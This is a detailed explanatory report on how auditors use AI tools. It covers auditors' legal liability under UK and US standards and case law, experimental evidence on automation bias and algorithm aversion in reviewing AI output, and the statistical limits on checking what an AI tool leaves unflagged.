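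Partners cannot escape liability by delegating the work either. Law360's *PCAOB Case Expands Legal Exposure For Audit Failures* describes a PCAOB decision against a partner who had left audit work to assistants. The partner could not limit liability to work done personally, and had to make sure that someone fixed any shortcomings found. The assistants were human, but a partner who had left the work to software would hardly be in a stronger position.

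People elsewhere in a US firm may also be liable. In June 2024 the PCAOB lowered the threshold for holding individual auditors liable for their firm's violations from recklessness to negligence, provided they contributed to the violation directly and substantially (CFO Brew, 2024). Under that wording, a partner who approved an AI tool for reading contracts for the whole firm without testing it on scans could face a case of their own.

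### Why the tool is not an expert

Auditors often need help from specialists such as property valuers and actuaries, but the rules on using specialists don't cover AI tools. ISA 620, the international standard on using an auditor's expert, defines an expert as "an individual or organization" with expertise in a field other than accounting or auditing. An AI tool that reads contracts is neither an individual nor an organization, and deciding when a sale counts as revenue is accounting. The PCAOB similarly defines a specialist in AS 1201 as a person. It also treats information technology as part of auditing for this purpose, so its rules on specialists don't cover even a human data scientist who works on the audit.

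ISA 620 requires the auditor to evaluate an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, agree the scope of the work and each side's role, and then evaluate the findings, including the assumptions and source data. This process assumes the expert is someone who can declare a conflict of interest, accept instructions and explain a conclusion. A valuer who works carelessly may also lose a professional licence or face a claim. A firm can test software and stop using it, but can't hold it to an agreement.

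An organisation that uses AI can still be an auditor's expert. If an audit firm hires a valuation company to appraise an office block, and the company uses a machine-learning model, the company is the expert and the model is one of its methods. The auditor then has to examine the model's assumptions as part of evaluating the expert's work.

Under ISA 620, the auditor is solely responsible for the audit opinion, even when using a human expert's work, and may not mention the expert in a clean report unless the law requires it. Classifying an AI tool as an expert would therefore still leave the auditor solely responsible for the opinion.

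In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation. The case is small and binds no court in an audit dispute, but it shows that a business can expect little sympathy if it blames its own software.

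### When AI output counts as evidence

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, predates language models and has no special rules for AI. In 2022 the IAASB proposed a replacement that would have counted information as audit evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it. The board later merged that work into a larger project.

An auditor signing at the end of 2026 works under the old ISA 500, because its revision is still a draft. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board unanimously approved new drafts of ISA 500 and two related standards in June 2026. The IAASB (2026) published them on 5 August and, in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, invites comments until 15 December. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* outlines the drafts' new definition of audit evidence, which is meant to suit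 a digital environment. In its updated work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027. It also plans non-authoritative material on technology and quality management, which will add no duties.

The US has already changed its rules on evidence, though not specifically for AI. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) revised two standards to address "technology-assisted analysis", meaning the analysis of electronic information with technology-based tools. According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the first accounts affected at a company with a calendar financial year are those for 2026.

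Under the amended standards, auditors have clearer duties to investigate the items that their analysis picks out in a test of details, which examines individual transactions or balances. An auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes must achieve both. If an auditor uses the contract reader both to help identify risks and to test revenue, it must be good enough for the revenue test, which is more demanding. Auditors must also evaluate the reliability of external information that the company passes on electronically, such as the customer's letter.

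In the manufacturer's case, the provision on investigation would cover the 40 contracts that the tool flagged, which the senior investigated. The mistake was among the 2,960 that the tool did not flag. For those, only the general duty to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence applies, and it does not specify how many contracts the auditor must examine.

The PCAOB stated that the amendments address neither matters specific to AI nor how firms approve their tools, so they don't cover problems such as a model that gives different answers to the same question. The amendments still apply to AI, because the board defines a tool broadly, as specialised software that examines or analyses information used as evidence or otherwise generates information to aid the auditor's judgement. An AI contract reader fits that description. In CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit*, the accountant Svetlana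 Gadzhieva writes that firms assume the existing standards permit AI if they validate it properly, but that the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this and offers no safe harbour.

PCAOB officials have known about this uncertainty for some time. *Leading with Clarity* (PCAOB, 2025), a speech given at a November 2025 meeting, warned that the board must not become the outlier that accidentally discourages useful technology. *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding, reports that all three board members who spoke at that meeting called for regulatory clarity.

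A year later the guidance was still being planned. As of late November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project for an AI standard. It lists a research project on data and technology, and the projects on fraud and going concern may also look at technology. Staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and auditors, but the PCAOB does not define the term there or give a date. Its inspectors are already asking about AI. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE*, Christine Gunia of the PCAOB said inspectors would keep focusing on it in 2026 and that "the human element cannot be removed".

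### What the directors owe

Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's directors may not approve its accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. This duty applies however the company prepared its figures. If the manufacturer's own software had also missed the return letter, the directors would still be responsible for the overstated profit.

Directors' legal position depends heavily on what they knew. A director who approves non-compliant accounts commits an offence if they knew of or were reckless about the problem and failed to take reasonable steps. Each director must also confirm, in the directors' report, that they know of no relevant information the auditor lacks. If the finance director negotiated the return letter and kept it out of the discussion with the auditor, giving this confirmation could be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

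Suppose instead that the letter was in the files all along and nobody at the company had thought about its effect on revenue. The directors may have been careless, but probably not criminal. The company could sue them for failing to use reasonable care and skill, and the Financial Conduct Authority could take action over misleading information to the market. The FRC can discipline directors who belong to an accountancy body, but it has no general power to punish the others for bad accounts.

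### What negligence law would ask

A company that loses money after a bad audit can sue the audit firm in contract and in negligence. Outsiders find it much harder to claim. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), a company had relied on a business's audited accounts when buying its shares and then taking it over. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed a duty to the audited company and to its shareholders as a body, but not to investors deciding whether to buy shares. Someone who bought the manufacturer's shares in March would therefore normally have no claim against its auditor, unless the firm had taken on responsibility to that buyer directly.

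The manufacturer would then have to show that the firm fell below the standard of a reasonably competent auditor. The tool's mistake alone would not be enough, because an audit gives only reasonable assurance. A court would look at how the firm had tested the tool, what it had told the team about scans, how risky the year-end sales were, and whether anybody had opened a sample of the unflagged contracts. Auditing standards would be strong evidence of what competence required. Following a common practice would usually help the firm, but English judges can reject a practice they find illogical. Pointing out that other firms also accept what the tool leaves unflagged would be a weak defence if a dozen spot checks would have exposed the problem with scans.

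Replacing a junior with software may make negligence harder to prove. The firm is liable for a junior who carelessly overlooks the letter, even if the partner supervised well. But software can't be careless in law, so if the firm chose the tool sensibly, tested it and reviewed its work with care, the manufacturer may be unable to show that anyone was negligent. Its lawyers would probably reply that reading the contracts was the firm's own work, however the firm chose to do it, and that a court should ask whether a competent auditor reading this contract would have missed the letter. English courts have not settled this question for audits, and the answer could decide a case in which everyone involved acted reasonably.

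Audit firms may eventually face a legal risk for not using AI, too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. If AI contract readers become cheap and reliable, a claimant could argue that a firm ignored an obvious precaution by checking only 50 contracts by hand.

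The company must also show that the bad audit caused its loss. Suppose the manufacturer's board, believing the year had been profitable, kept a failing factory open and lost another £6 million there. In *AssetCo v Grant Thornton* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld damages for similar losses, which a company had run up by continuing to trade after negligent audits. A court can then reduce the damages for the company's own carelessness. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the Supreme Court left in place a 50% reduction. With the same reduction, the audit firm here would owe £3 million. If it pays the developer £200,000 a year and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, it can recover at most £200,000. The firm or its insurer must bear the other £2.8 million.

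The audit firm can't limit its liability as easily as its supplier can. Under the Companies Act 2006, a term that limits an auditor's liability to the company for negligence is void unless the shareholders have approved it. Even then, it may cover only one financial year, and a court will enforce it only so far as it is fair and reasonable. The engagement partner is better protected from civil claims. The Act requires the partner to sign the audit report in their own name on behalf of the firm, but signing doesn't add to the partner's civil liability. A partner in a limited liability partnership is therefore more likely to face regulatory action than a civil claim.

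In the US, state law governs negligence claims against auditors by anyone other than the client, and New York's courts have long required a relationship close to a contract. Investors who sue under the main federal anti-fraud rule must prove that the auditor intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. Suing is easier for them if the audited accounts were part of the registration documents for a share offering. The auditor must then prove that it made a reasonable investigation, and an unchecked list from an AI tool would be very unlikely to prove that.

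### Sanctions, and the lack of a decided case

The FRC, the UK audit regulator, can fine the firm and the partner for breaching audit requirements, and bar the partner from auditing, without showing that anyone lost money. After the outsourcing company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the FRC fined KPMG £21 million and its lead partner £350,000 for failures in the audits. Carillion's liquidators separately sued KPMG for £1.3 billion and settled. AI played no part in the case, but a serious failure with an AI tool could also lead to both regulatory action and a lawsuit.

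In the US, the PCAOB can fine, suspend or bar auditors of listed companies, and the SEC can do much the same and also take them to court. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the SEC is setting up a group for audit cases while the PCAOB's enforcement budget shrinks. Ryan Wolfe, the chief accountant in the SEC's enforcement division, expects the group to pursue fundamental failures, such as a missing quality reviewer where one is required, rather than second-guess auditors' judgements. If he is right, a team that never looked at its AI output would be at greater risk of enforcement than one that examined it and drew the wrong conclusion.

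As of late 2026, no court or audit regulator appears to have published a decision on an auditor who relied on a faulty AI finding. CalCPA's article claims that the PCAOB has criticised firms in recent inspection reports for using AI to find odd journal entries without documenting how they calibrated it or dealt with false alarms, but the article names no report. In any case, an inspection finding is a criticism of the work, not a ruling on liability.

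The closest English ruling, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), concerns lawyers. The High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited invented authorities, and held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. A court could easily apply that reasoning to an auditor who relied on a contract summary without opening the contract. It would be harder to apply to the 2,960 contracts that the tool passed over. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, but the senior had only a list of 40 contracts that did not include the one that mattered.

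## How well do auditors catch errors in AI output?

No published study appears to have measured how many AI errors practising auditors catch on real audits. The evidence comes from a few experiments on how much auditors rely on AI, from records of firms that adopted it, and from many tests on people in other jobs. In the best-documented audit experiment, auditors gave AI too little weight. Research in other fields also finds that people trust AI when it is wrong, and several of the usual remedies have not made people better at telling good output from bad.

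*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents on audit tasks, using client files that its developers generated from aggregate statistics and auditors' expertise. The best models completed substantial parts of the working papers much faster than auditors do, but their work was not yet usable without professional review. The developers add that an agent's value depends partly on how easily an auditor can review its output.

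### Two ways to misjudge a result

A reviewer can accept a wrong result, sometimes because of automation bias, or reject a right one. One cause of wrong rejection is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount even good advice because it comes from a machine.

| | Auditor accepts the result | Auditor rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Good use of the tool | Good evidence wasted |
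| AI is wrong | The error gets through | The error is caught |

Acceptance rates alone can't separate good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose two auditors each review 100 AI findings, ten of which are wrong, and each accepts 90, but one rejects the ten wrong findings while the other rejects ten correct ones and accepts all ten errors. Their acceptance rates are the same.

Both mistakes can leave a misstatement in the accounts. An auditor misses an overstated sale by trusting a tool that wrongly passed it, or by dismissing a tool that correctly flagged it. The chance that an audit test misses a misstatement therefore depends on three things:

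detection risk = 1 − [d × a + (1 − d) × c]

Here d is the chance that the tool flags the misstatement, a is the chance that the auditor acts on a correct flag, and c is the chance that the auditor finds a misstatement the tool missed.

In the example of the manufacturer with heavy year-end sales, the tool missed 20% of misstatements and the reviewer caught half of those, which gave an audit risk of 4%, assuming she acted on every correct flag. If she dismisses 30% of the correct flags, detection risk becomes 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 34%, and audit risk rises to 13.6%, above the 5% target. Audit risk would be lower, at 8%, if she accepted the tool's output without question.

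### When good evidence comes from a machine

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist. The gap was widest when the client had used relatively objective inputs. The design and figures below come from an earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, and may differ from those in the final article.

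The participants were 170 audit seniors from Big Four firms, with four years' experience on average. Each played the senior in charge of auditing a fictional bank. The bank had to estimate its allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover in full. The allowance depends on the value of the property securing each loan. The auditors' firm had used three property price indices to update old valuations, while the bank had used only the two most favourable. By the firm's estimate, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers preferred to make no adjustment.

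Half the experiment varied who had produced the firm's evidence. Some seniors learned that it came from an in-house valuation group, others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The methods, reports and descriptions of reliability were identical. The other half varied how the bank had made its estimate. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgement and a mixture of methods. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data in the same way to every loan. Each senior then proposed an adjustment, with these averages:

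| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement, mixed methods | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |
| Market data, uniform method | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |

Whether the evidence came from AI or a human made no significant difference when the bank's method was plainly subjective. When the method looked orderly, seniors with AI evidence asked for 40% of the disputed $28 million, while those with human evidence asked for 71%. If the four groups were about equal in size, that gap is roughly 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which is large for an experiment of this kind. The orderly method was no safer than the subjective one, because replacing a single index would have changed the estimate for every loan.

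Seniors in both groups agreed strongly that their firm regarded the source as credible, so they hadn't simply decided that the AI was unreliable. The averages were 5.92 out of 7 for the specialists and 5.61 for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Seniors also rated the quality of the bank's evidence more highly when its method was uniform, whether the contrary evidence came from the specialists or the AI. But a higher rating led to a smaller proposed adjustment only in the AI group. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors probably use whether evidence comes from a human as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about its content.

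The result is less solid than the averages suggest because it depends on excluding 29 people who misremembered a key fact of the case, such as how the bank made its estimate. With all 199 participants included, the bank's method no longer makes a statistically significant difference to the effect of the AI (p = 0.16, compared with 0.02 after the exclusions). The researchers argue, reasonably, that inattentive participants only add noise, but real audit teams have inattentive members too.

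The experiment is also old. Only 4% of the seniors had worked with AI on an audit, while KPMG now says all its auditors use its AI platform. And the case had no single correct answer, so the experiment shows that seniors gave identical evidence less weight when it came from AI, but not how often they would reject an AI finding that was demonstrably right.

Giving auditors some control over the tool might reduce their aversion to it. In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) studied whether auditors rely on AI more when they can provide input to it, using a fair value estimate (what an asset would sell for). According to Huang and colleagues, the effect depended on each auditor's external locus of control, or belief that outside forces rather than their own actions determine what happens. A firm therefore can't assume that allowing input will affect all its auditors in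 the same way. Input could also complicate review, because an auditor who chose the tool's assumptions would be partly checking their own work.

In an experiment by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, the way a firm described an AI system's ability to adapt also influenced users' trust and reliance (Gies College of Business, 2025). A firm that describes a tool differently may therefore change how often its staff accept the output, without making the output any more or less accurate.

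### False alarms, supervisors and inherited tests

Auditors can learn from experience to ignore a tool. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, gave practising auditors red flags from a data analytics tool and varied how often the tool raised false alarms. When false alarms were more common, the auditors responded to the red flags with less professional scepticism. This differs from algorithm aversion, because the auditors had a reason to doubt the tool. It can still do harm, because a flag that matters looks the same as a false alarm.

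The finding suggests that an audit could catch fewer misstatements if the firm tried to make its tool safer by lowering the threshold for flagging a sale. Suppose a tool flags 40 sales, including 80% of the misstated ones, and the auditor properly investigates 90% of the flags. Together they find 72% of the misstatements. With a lower threshold, the tool flags 400 sales, including 95% of the misstated ones, but the tired auditor properly investigates only 60% of the flags, and together they find 57% of the misstatements.

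Who built the test also affects how auditors treat its results. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues presented auditors with a data analytic test that had found a red flag for fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test were less inclined to take sceptical action than those who had developed it. The researchers attribute this to weaker psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own.

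In co-auditing, specialists at the centre of a large firm build its AI tools, and audit teams around the world then run them. The senior who gets a red flag on a live audit has therefore almost always inherited the test, which is the condition that weakened scepticism in the experiment.

Supervisors can make matters worse. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment on estimates of impairment, which is a fall in an asset's value that a company must record as a loss. When a supervisor worried that auditors had been too sensitive to signs of impairment, auditors who thought their tool was sophisticated were more likely to expect credit for reaching the conclusion the client wanted. When the supervisor worried that they had been too lax, their view of the tool made no difference. The researchers suggest a "halo effect". An impressive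 tool may make it easier for a junior auditor to justify agreeing with a supervisor who wants to keep the client happy.

### What changes with generative AI

Generative AI can help auditors think of things to check. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novice and experienced auditors assessed fraud risk with or without it. Novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with it did best.

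This doesn't mean that a novice with AI can replace an experienced reviewer. A count of relevant risks rewards people for adopting good suggestions, and a bad suggestion does little harm in a brainstorming task. Three irrelevant items in an AI tool's list of twelve fraud risks waste some of the auditor's time, but if the tool misreads three of twelve contracts, the accounts may be wrong. Experienced auditors kept their lead when both groups had the same tool, which suggests that knowledge of auditing still matters.

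Experienced auditors may doubt that they understand the AI tool itself. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments in which experienced auditors, who would ordinarily review a junior's work, consistently ranked advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. Low confidence does not necessarily mean low ability, but a manager who lacks confidence could either approve the output without proper scrutiny or distrust all of it.

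Research on other professionals gives some idea of how people check AI analysis without instructions. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes how 22 professional data analysts did this under observation. They first looked at what the tool had done, and when something looked odd, they checked whether the result made sense given the data. An auditor who works in this order would catch a tool that ran the wrong test, but would be more likely to miss a sensible test run on the wrong data, because nothing in the procedure would look odd.

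### Evidence from working firms

Experiments use short, artificial cases. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) covers real firms, but it studies accountants preparing accounts rather than auditors checking them. It draws on a survey of 277 accountants and records from 79 small and mid-sized companies. Accountants who used generative AI supported more clients, kept ledgers with about 12% more detail and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. These results don't measure how many wrong entries got through.

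Partners at the largest audit firms are positive about AI. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 17 partners and technology leaders from the eight biggest US firms, including nine people from the Big Four, discussed its use in audits in interviews. All but one reported using it extensively. They said its main purpose was to improve audit quality by finding anomalies, assessing risk and moving people to harder work, and that the main obstacle was recruiting and training skilled staff. Partners who have paid for a tool are not neutral judges of it, and the interviews did not measure how well their staff review its output.

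Audit outcomes, such as restatements, are firmer evidence. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Staff CVs from the 36 largest US accounting firms show how many AI specialists each employed between 2010 and 2019. When a firm's share of AI staff rose by one standard deviation over three years, the likelihood that its clients would restate their accounts fell by 5.0%, and the likelihood of a material restatement fell by 1.4%. The link was stronger in the later years and did not hold for software staff in general. The clients' own use of AI made no difference.

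*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, a summary of the archival study by Law and Shen, also links AI to higher audit quality. Audit offices that adopted AI more accurately assessed whether clients were going concerns and whether the clients' internal controls worked.

The two sets of results differ on fees and jobs. Law and Shen report that fees stayed the same and that AI led to more auditor jobs, especially at junior and middle levels. In the CV data, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI staff is associated with fees 2.1% lower after three years and 11.8% fewer junior staff after four. The results differ possibly because the CV data count AI staff across a whole firm, while Law and Shen look at individual offices. These are correlations, and they can change with the measure of AI.

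Even if AI caused the improvement in quality, reviewers may not have caught its errors. Suppose junior staff used to miss 40% of misstatements and their manager caught half of those, so 20% got through. The firm then brings in a tool that misses only 10%. The manager trusts it completely and catches none of the misstatements it misses, so 10% get through. The firm's restatements fall and its audits are better, although human review has stopped working.

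AI could also have improved these audits by giving staff more time for risky areas. Firms that can afford AI specialists may also have better training and safer clients, though the lack of any link with general software staff makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Restatements also count only errors that somebody eventually found. If the tool, the auditor and the company all miss a misstatement and nobody discovers it later, the audit is counted as a good one. The CV data stop in 2019, before audit firms had language model output to review.

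### What happens in other fields

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The experiments covered many kinds of task, and most used older AI rather than generative models. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

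g = (average score of A − average score of B) ÷ standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Accepting or rejecting an audit finding is a decision, so the loss is more relevant to auditing.

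*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A plausible explanation is that people who are better at the task than the AI can tell when to overrule it, while people who are worse at the task overrule it at the wrong times.

Experience with the particular task therefore matters more than seniority. A partner who has negotiated loan agreements may improve an AI's reading of one, but might make the output worse by second-guessing a tool that matches 200,000 invoices more accurately than any person could.

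*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes how AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as if it were independent of their own. Auditors could easily do the same. If a senior auditor and a tool read the same forged invoice and agree, the auditor may think she has two pieces of evidence when she has only one.

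These averages were already becoming dated when they were published. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. An October 2026 update by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that this did not mean the problem was fading. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by g = 0.53, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it if scores follow a bell curve. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

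Results in the update varied widely, and about 93% of the variation in both comparisons reflected real differences between results rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. An audit firm also can't legally leave the opinion to an AI working alone, however well it performs. The practical comparison is therefore often with auditors who have no AI, and auditors with AI usually do better than they do. But the figures count against the assumption that a human check always improves on what the AI can do alone.

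### Which changes improve review?

Most of the evidence suggests that explanations written by the AI itself don't help reviewers find its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether they were correct or not. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

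*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested a task much closer to audit work, in which people checked data that AI had extracted from documents. Some got the full source text, some only the relevant passages, and some an explanation from a language model. Those with passages judged the answers about as well as those with the full text, and faster. Those with explanations were also quick, but were less likely to detect errors. This misplaced reliance on the explanations appeared to be worse for complex answers.

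For an audit tool, this supports showing the clause beside the extracted figure and leaving out the paragraph on why the figure is right.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a proper explanation of how an inherited test had been developed restored some of the auditors' scepticism. Brazel, one of the researchers, says in AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* that this worked substantially better than inheriting the test with little explanation, though not as well as developing it oneself. He describes it as a practical, low-cost step. The auditor learns from such an explanation what the tool looks for and where it might go wrong, whereas an AI's defence of its own answer mainly gives the reader reasons to agree.

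Warnings do not reliably help people judge AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an online experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting that showed where the model was uncertain, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, so a firm that counted only wrong acceptances would have recorded all three as successes. But they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor decision.

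There is better evidence for making people think before they see the AI's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this reduced overreliance but took more effort. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so audit firms that judge software by staff satisfaction might remove the features that best prevent it. The protocol by Huang and colleagues includes an independent first estimate, but nobody has yet tested this step on accountants.

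According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, people rely on AI more when checking its output themselves takes a lot of effort. Auditors are therefore likely to check AI output least on the documents that take longest to check, such as a 90-page lease, and these are often the documents where it most needs checking. Budgeting more hours should help, but a tool that cuts the check from ten minutes to one may help more, provided the shorter check would reveal the same errors.

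Encouraging scepticism through pay and promotion is harder. In the experiment by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, consistent rewards for scepticism made auditors significantly more sceptical, but brought no improvement when the tool raised many false alarms and further work was less likely to find a misstatement. A firm whose tool raises many false alarms would therefore have to reduce them before a bonus could do much good.

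Rewarding auditors for scepticism can backfire. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, studied incentives without AI. Auditors saw sceptical action as a risk to themselves, because it takes time and may find nothing. When rewards made them more anxious to avoid that risk, they became less sensitive to red flags and less willing to report severe ones to their managers. Supervisors could fix this by consistently rewarding scepticism, even when it took time and found nothing. On an AI-assisted audit, this would mean praising a senior who spends a day on a flag that turns out to be harmless, even if the client is complaining about the bill.

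Another idea is to reduce algorithm aversion by making auditors less defensive. Gies College of Business (2026) describes experiments that test whether auditors are more receptive to AI-based information after writing about their strongest professional skills. Even if this works, more receptive auditors could accept more wrong results as well as more correct ones, so a trial would need to count both.

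### A failure of review at Deloitte Australia

The best-known public failure to catch AI errors at a large accounting firm happened in consulting. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report on a system that penalizes welfare recipients. An expert in welfare law noticed that the report cited studies that did not exist, misquoted a judge and included a fake reference to a court decision, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed that a generative AI model had helped produce the report. The government said the corrections left the main substance of the review intact.

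The government called the work an "independent assurance review", but it was not an audit of accounts, and no audit opinion depended on it. The case can't be used to estimate how often auditors miss AI errors, but it shows that a Big Four firm's review process can let through errors that an outside reader with the right knowledge can find.

Similar cases have followed. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), a blog post for internal auditors, refers to recent headlines about a few well-known but unnamed accounting firms. In some of those cases, human reviewers did not notice that the AI's sources did not exist. Development Corporate's *AI Hallucinations in Consulting Reports Are Now an Enterprise Due Diligence Crisis* relays a claim by GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, that 60% of the references in a December 2025 EY advisory report appear to be invented. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding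 such errors, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

One accountant quoted in Accounting Today's *False info, real problems* guesses that in cases like these "people assumed someone else had already validated the content". She calls this a problem of control design rather than of AI. Drew Armanino, who leads the AI practice at the US accounting firm Armanino, blames overreliance. Both could be right, and an audit team is exposed to both problems because its work passes through layers of seniors, managers and partners. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors together catch 75%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

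## Which AI results can an auditor not check?

The welfare-law expert who exposed the invented references in Deloitte Australia's report could look each of them up. With some AI results, a reviewer has nothing to look up, and others are too numerous to look up before the accounts are due. In either case, even an alert and experienced auditor may be unable to tell whether the AI is right.

An AI result is uncheckable if the audit team could not settle it with the evidence and skill it has, however long it spent. This differs from a result that the team knows how to check but lacks the time or money to. For example, the team can check an AI summary of a 90-page lease by reading the lease. But if the landlord and tenant later changed the rent in a conversation that neither of them recorded, no document will show whether the rent in the summary is still right.

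What the auditor should do next depends on whether a result takes many hours to check or can't be checked at all. In the first case, the team must find the hours or another test that works as well. In the second, extra hours won't help, and the team needs new evidence or someone with other skills. If it can get neither on a material matter, it may have to qualify its opinion. An uncheckable result can become checkable, for example when the landlord answers a letter about the rent.

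### Errors the tool never flags

Suppose a company's ledger has 1,000,000 entries for the year, and 200 of them are misstated. The auditor's tool flags 80% of the misstated entries, but it also flags 1% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |
| Total | 10,158 | 989,842 | 1,000,000 |

A reviewer investigates every flag and recognises 144 (90%) of the 160 misstated entries among them. She leaves 56 errors in the ledger: 16 that she misjudged and 40 that the tool did not flag. Even a perfect reviewer would leave those 40. Improving the tool would help slightly more. If it flagged 90% of the misstated entries instead of 80%, and the reviewer still recognised 90% of those, 38 errors would remain.

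She could look for the 40 by sampling the unflagged entries, but a random sample of 300 has only about a 1.2% chance of including even one of them. A clean sample is almost worthless as evidence that the errors are absent, because the sample would nearly always come back clean even if they were there. For a 95% chance of including at least one, she would have to draw about 71,000 entries. She could check any single unflagged entry, but checking them all would be too expensive for any audit.

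These figures are counts, but materiality depends on amounts. If each of the 40 entries overstates profit by £500, the total is £20,000, which is trivial for a company with a £5 million materiality threshold. If each is a fictitious sale of £150,000, the total is £6 million, and the accounts are materially misstated.

The auditor can also use amounts to sample better, by making an entry's chance of selection proportional to its value. A £150,000 sale is then 100 times as likely to be drawn as a £1,500 one. If the unflagged entries total £2 billion, 300 such draws have about a 59% chance of hitting at least one of the fictitious sales. This method works much less well for understated amounts, and not at all for transactions that nobody recorded.

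The tool is still far better at finding errors than the random sample it might replace. A random sample of 300 entries from the whole ledger would have about a 6% chance of including any of the 200 misstated ones, while the tool and the reviewer together find 144. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher chance of faulty output from an AI procedure if it could reduce audit risk by much more than the alternatives. But the firm would be wrong to treat the other 989,842 entries as cleared.

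### What does a low risk score prove?

An entry that the tool has passed is less likely to be misstated than one it has not examined. One in 5,000 of all entries was misstated, compared with about one in 24,700 of those the tool passed, which is roughly a fifth of the rate. A low score is therefore some evidence that an entry is correct, and the dispute is about how much an auditor may rely on it.

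A tool's average detection rate can hide which kinds of misstatement it misses. Suppose 160 of 200 misstatements are careless mistakes and 40 are fictitious sales disguised to look ordinary. If the tool flags all the mistakes and none of the fictitious sales, it still finds 80% of misstatements. A low score from this tool is excellent evidence that an entry is not a careless mistake, but no evidence that it is not a fictitious sale. An auditor who knows only the 80% figure can't tell that the tool misses every fictitious sale.

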